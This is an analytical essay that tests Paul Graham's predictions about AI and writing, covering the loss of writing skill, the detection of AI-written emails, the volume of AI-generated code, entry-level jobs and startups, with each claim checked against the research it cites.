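In *Writes and Write-Nots* (October 2024), Graham predicted that "in a couple decades there won't be many people who can write". He said he was usually reluctant to make predictions about technology but felt fairly confident about this one. The prediction can't be checked until the mid-2040s, but his reasoning can be tested now.

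Graham begins by arguing that many people have trouble writing well because it requires clear thinking, which is hard. Yet many jobs require writing, and the more prestigious ones tend to require more of it. A few people could pay someone else to write for them, as John F. Kennedy did, or plagiarise, as Martin Luther King did, but nearly everyone else whose job required writing had to learn.

Graham cites eminent professors who turn out to be plagiarists as evidence of this pressure. They usually steal mundane boilerplate. He argues that anyone even halfway decent at writing could have produced it with no effort, so these professors are not. But they could also have been lazy or short of time, so the thefts are weaker evidence of poor writing ability than he suggests.

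AI removes the pressure to write, because people can have it write for them at school and at work. In an earlier post, which In Retrospect's *Losing thinking by losing writing* reproduces, Graham said people were switching to ChatGPT with "almost indecent haste" and that the median piece of writing could be by AI within a year. In the essay, he expects people who are merely OK at writing to disappear, leaving good writers and people he calls write-nots, who can't write because they never had to learn.

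Graham accepts that other skills, such as blacksmithing, have mostly disappeared without seeming to cause a problem, but he thinks writing is different because "there's a kind of thinking that can only be done by writing". A world of writes and write-nots would therefore also be one of "thinks and think-nots". He compares this with physical strength. Before industrialisation most people's jobs made them strong, whereas now only people who choose to work out are strong. He expects that, in the same way, only people who choose to be smart will be.

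### Whether the middle disappears

Graham's comparison with strength supports only part of his forecast. Machines removed most people's need to be strong, and the average office worker is presumably weaker than a farm labourer was. But plenty of people are still moderately strong because they go to the gym now and then or dig the garden. Graham gives a good reason to expect the average writer to get worse, but no separate reason to expect moderately good writers to disappear. That would happen if people either practised writing seriously or gave it up. More likely, they will practise in different amounts, because some people like writing a little, some will have readers who object to AI text, and schools can keep requiring it.

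In a post that seems to predate the essay, Graham said schools should hold some classes in which students use AI and others in which they learn to write without it. He expected people to reply that AI is no different from the electronic calculator, and answered that the cases are very different because writing involves much more thinking, or at least should.

If Graham is right that writing teaches people to think, losing the ability to write would do more harm than losing the ability to do long division. That doesn't mean people are more likely to lose it, because parents, teachers and employers have a stronger motive to preserve it. Schools kept teaching arithmetic after calculators arrived, even though less was at stake. The forecast in the essay will come true only if schools ignore the advice in the post, or if they follow it and it doesn't work.

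Research on AI in schools gives his worry some support. In *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (November 2026), Education Week reported on a Stanford review of 1,686 papers, only 52 of which could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently. Graham describes the second use, having AI write the essay. But students can also use the same software as a tutor, so a lot depends on what teachers ask for.

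### Whether writing is thinking

Dan Shipper, who runs the media and software company Every, replied to Graham on 1 November 2024 in *Writing as a Way of Thinking* (Shipper, 2024). He accepts that writing is a way of thinking but denies that it is the only one. Socrates and Plato preferred conversation, and Plato complained that a text cannot talk back to its reader. A chatbot can talk back, and Shipper has used ChatGPT's voice mode to explore subjects from quantum mechanics to philosophy.

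Graham claimed only that one kind of thinking requires writing, so this objection doesn't quite contradict him. Shipper offers a plausible account of which kind he meant. He says that putting thoughts into a line of words exposes fallacies and vagueness, and records the thoughts so that the writer can return to them and improve them. But the objection does weaken Graham's conclusion. People who lost this kind of thinking would still have the others, so "think-nots" is an exaggeration.

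Shipper's main evidence is managers, who already direct people much as he expects everyone to direct AI. A good manager still has to define the problem, decide what to delegate, and think again when the results come in. But managers are an imperfect test of Graham's argument. Shipper himself says that they do much of their work through writing and that the better writers are more effective, which is close to Graham's view. Most managers also learned to write before they were allowed to delegate, while Graham is worried about people who delegate from the start.

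Graham believes writers do their thinking while they draft. *Why you should almost never use AI to write anything*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes an earlier essay in which he says that half the ideas in an essay are "ones you thought of while you were writing it". Someone who asks AI for a finished draft misses those ideas, although correcting the draft may prompt others.

Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues looked for such a difference in *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025). They asked 54 people to write short essays in three sessions, using ChatGPT, a search engine or neither, and recorded their brain activity with scalp electrodes. The ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain is linked. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote from the essay they had just written, compared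 with two of 18 in each of the other groups.

Eighteen people returned for a fourth session, in which former ChatGPT users wrote unaided. Their connectivity was weaker than that of people who had written unaided in the earlier sessions. The difference could reflect lack of practice rather than harm from ChatGPT, because they were writing unaided for the first time in the experiment and the others had already done it three times. Graham worries about lack of practice, so the result fits his argument fairly well. But the groups were tiny, connectivity does not measure how well anyone thinks, and a few twenty-minute essays cannot show what happens to a person who never learns to write.

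### Messages written by AI

Graham also dislikes receiving text written by AI, including emails. This complaint could be justified even if his forecast about how AI will affect people's thinking is wrong.

Simon Willison writes in *21 posts tagged “paul-graham”*, a page of his software blog, that Nigerians on Twitter took offence in April 2024 at Graham's suggestion that the word "delve" is a sign of bad writing. Formal Nigerian English has a slightly different vocabulary. The word had attracted attention as a possible sign of ChatGPT because articles on the medical research site PubMed were using it 10 to 100 times more than a few years before.

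Willison thinks the journalist Alex Hern may have found the connection. AI companies pay people to compare a model's answers and pick the best, then train the model on those choices. They often hire in countries such as Nigeria, where many people have excellent English and wages are low. If those workers picked the formal English they knew, the model learned it from them, and readers like Graham now risk mistaking the workers' own writing for AI output.

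A word can be strong evidence of AI in one group of writers and weak evidence in another. Suppose AI writes half of all emails and uses "delve" in 2% of the emails it writes. If human writers use it in 0.1% of theirs, about 95% of the emails containing the word were written by AI. If the human writers come from a place where the word is ten times as common, the figure falls to 67%, and a reader who treats the word as proof of AI will wrongly accuse someone about one time in three.

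Graham had better evidence for his later complaint. In a post that Willison quoted on 26 May 2026, he said that many founders now email him in a "hard-hitting journalistic style", and that he knows AI wrote these messages because "no founder ever wrote this way before". He has read founders' emails for two decades, so he could compare the new ones with the old. Still, he can't tell how often he is right. He said he had never "knowingly" finished an AI-written email signed by a human, but he may have finished some that he didn't recognise.

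Some readers are very good at recognizing AI-generated text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (2025), Jenna Russell and colleagues had five frequent users judge 300 articles, and the majority vote was wrong about only one. People who seldom used AI did little better than chance. Text from newer models may be harder to recognize, and a short email offers fewer clues than an article.

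Detection software has made worse mistakes. Weixin Liang and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 essays by non-native speakers of English, and on average the detectors attributed 61% of them to AI. *Paul Graham Flagged For AI Use*, a post on the blog Ninjas and Robots, scored a 2013 essay by Graham with four improvised software measures, and three made it look like AI. One of the three was how predictable the text was to GPT-2, an old language model, but the essay may have been predictable just because it was in GPT-2's training data.

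Graham said that receiving such an email "feels like being lied to". He concludes that the sender can't write well unaided, or feels unable to, and is trying to trick him. Whether it is a trick depends on what the reader expects. Few people feel cheated when a president uses a speechwriter, but an investor reads a founder's email partly to find out how the founder thinks. Alpert's (2026) writing guidelines are more permissive, allowing people to draft with AI if they stand behind every idea and every sentence. An email that met this standard would represent the sender's ideas honestly but would still mislead Graham about the sender's ability to write.

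His reaction also weakens his forecast. He wrote in the essay that almost all pressure to write had dissipated, but if investors ignore emails that sound like AI, founders still have a good reason to learn to write, though only as long as readers can tell AI writing from a person's.

### Lines of code and finished software

Programmers have handed their writing over to AI faster than most people. On 23 April 2026 Graham (2026) posted that he asks the startups in each YC batch what percentage of their code AI writes, and that it passed 75% "at least a year ago, maybe two". These are estimates by founders, who would like to impress him. Two years earlier would be spring 2024, before coding agents were in common use, so a date around spring 2025 is easier to believe.

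In February 2026 Graham gave the example of a programmer producing a thousand lines an hour. That leaves 3.6 seconds to read each line, so nobody working at that speed can be checking the code closely. YC's president, Garry Tan, soon said he was producing 37,000 lines a day across five projects, or about 3,100 an hour over a twelve-hour day. According to *Y Combinator’s CEO says he ships 37,000 lines of AI code* (2026), a developer who examined the results found inefficiencies, bloat and beginners' mistakes. Bloat raises the line count, so it is a poor measure of what a programmer has achieved.

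Two studies from 2026 use better measures. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a firm that had told them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This is evidence against the view that AI merely produces more bad code. But developers could also have doubled the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

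Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. At the top of that range, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before.

Graham's partial explanation for the gap is that AI suits projects limited by the production of text. A new startup may be such a project for a few months, while it is building a product and its mistakes affect few users. In most software work, people also have to agree on what to build, test it, and persuade someone to use it. Graham mainly sees very young companies, so his examples probably overstate what AI does for programmers elsewhere.

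Graham was less hopeful about AI and programming in 2023, when Tyler Cowen asked him on Conversations with Tyler whether AI would help Lisp, since an AI would not be put off by its notation. Graham said it would not, because models learn from code that people have written, and people have written less in Lisp. Cowen suggested that AI could write the missing code for other AIs to learn from. Graham replied that researchers had recently trained an AI on AI output and "it converges on crap". He added that someone might find a solution, but that a model would still need many human examples to start with.

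Federico Cassano and colleagues found one within weeks, releasing *Knowledge Transfer from High-Resource to Low-Resource Programming Languages for Code LLMs* in August 2023. They had a model translate Python functions into less common languages, including Racket, a descendant of Lisp. They tested each translation, threw away those that failed, and trained models on the rest, which made the models better at those languages. Training on AI output goes wrong when errors build up unnoticed, but running the code catches many of them. Graham was right that the process needs human examples to start, but they can be in another language.

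### Jobs, startups and the AI companies

Graham advises workers to avoid "scutwork", the dull, routine tasks that usually fall to juniors. He wrote in a post that it may be a mistake to ask which occupations are safest from AI, because AI "in its current form" is good at a certain way of working more than at certain jobs. Clarkson (2025), in *AI Is Good at Scutwork*, dates the post to 5 August 2025. Graham also said that lower-level programming jobs were "already disappearing", according to Briefly's *Paul Graham's guide to how you can save your job from AI*, and he advised people to find work that deeply interests them, as the way to become very good at it.

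The market for junior programmers was bad that summer. Nolan (2025), in *AI is gutting the next generation of talent*, reported that job openings for new graduates in technology had halved, and described AI as speeding up a wider decline in entry-level work. It is harder to say how much of this AI caused. Lee (2025), in *New evidence strongly suggests AI is killing jobs for young programmers*, spoke to Nicholas Bergson-Shilcock, head of the Recurse Center, which helps programmers improve their skills and find employers. He said the market was the worst since the centre started in 2011, but he dated the slump from late 2022 and blamed its first phase mainly on the wider economy. ChatGPT can hardly have started the slump, since it came out only in November 2022.

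Several people who replied to Graham asked how juniors would learn if AI did the routine work. He should find this a hard question, since "Writes and Write-Nots" argues that people learned to write, and so to think, because their jobs forced them to. Dull programming may have trained programmers in the same way. A beginner who follows his advice to avoid scutwork would lose that training and have to practice out of interest instead. Senior programmers can follow the advice more safely because they have already done that work.

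Graham is more optimistic about new companies. In June 2026 he argued that new firms can profit from AI in places where incumbents fail to. This is plausible because an established company has to work around its existing staff, customers and procedures. It also fits the gap that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found between writing code and releasing software, although they did not compare old firms with new ones. However, the study of 802 developers by He and colleagues shows that an employer can at least get its staff to produce more code changes.

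The same month, Graham said that investors were wrong to fear that AI labs would copy startups. One reason to agree is his 2023 remark, reported by Mollman, that AI solves more problems than its developers knew existed. A lab can't compete in markets it hasn't noticed, and it has too few people to enter all the markets it has noticed. But a lab can hurt an investor by copying only the most profitable startups, because venture capital funds depend on a few very large successes. YC is partly protected because it also owns a stake in OpenAI.

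Earlier in the year, Graham had taken the danger seriously enough to admire a defence against it. *The “Everything Gets Eaten” Scenario* (2026), a blog post of 1 March, describes his account of advising a startup that planned to connect the AI companies' models to one another. The business could survive even if those companies took over every other market, and Graham reportedly said he had never seen a plan so robust against that outcome. He may still have thought the outcome unlikely. The plan needs at least two AI companies to survive, because a single winner would leave the startup with nothing to connect.
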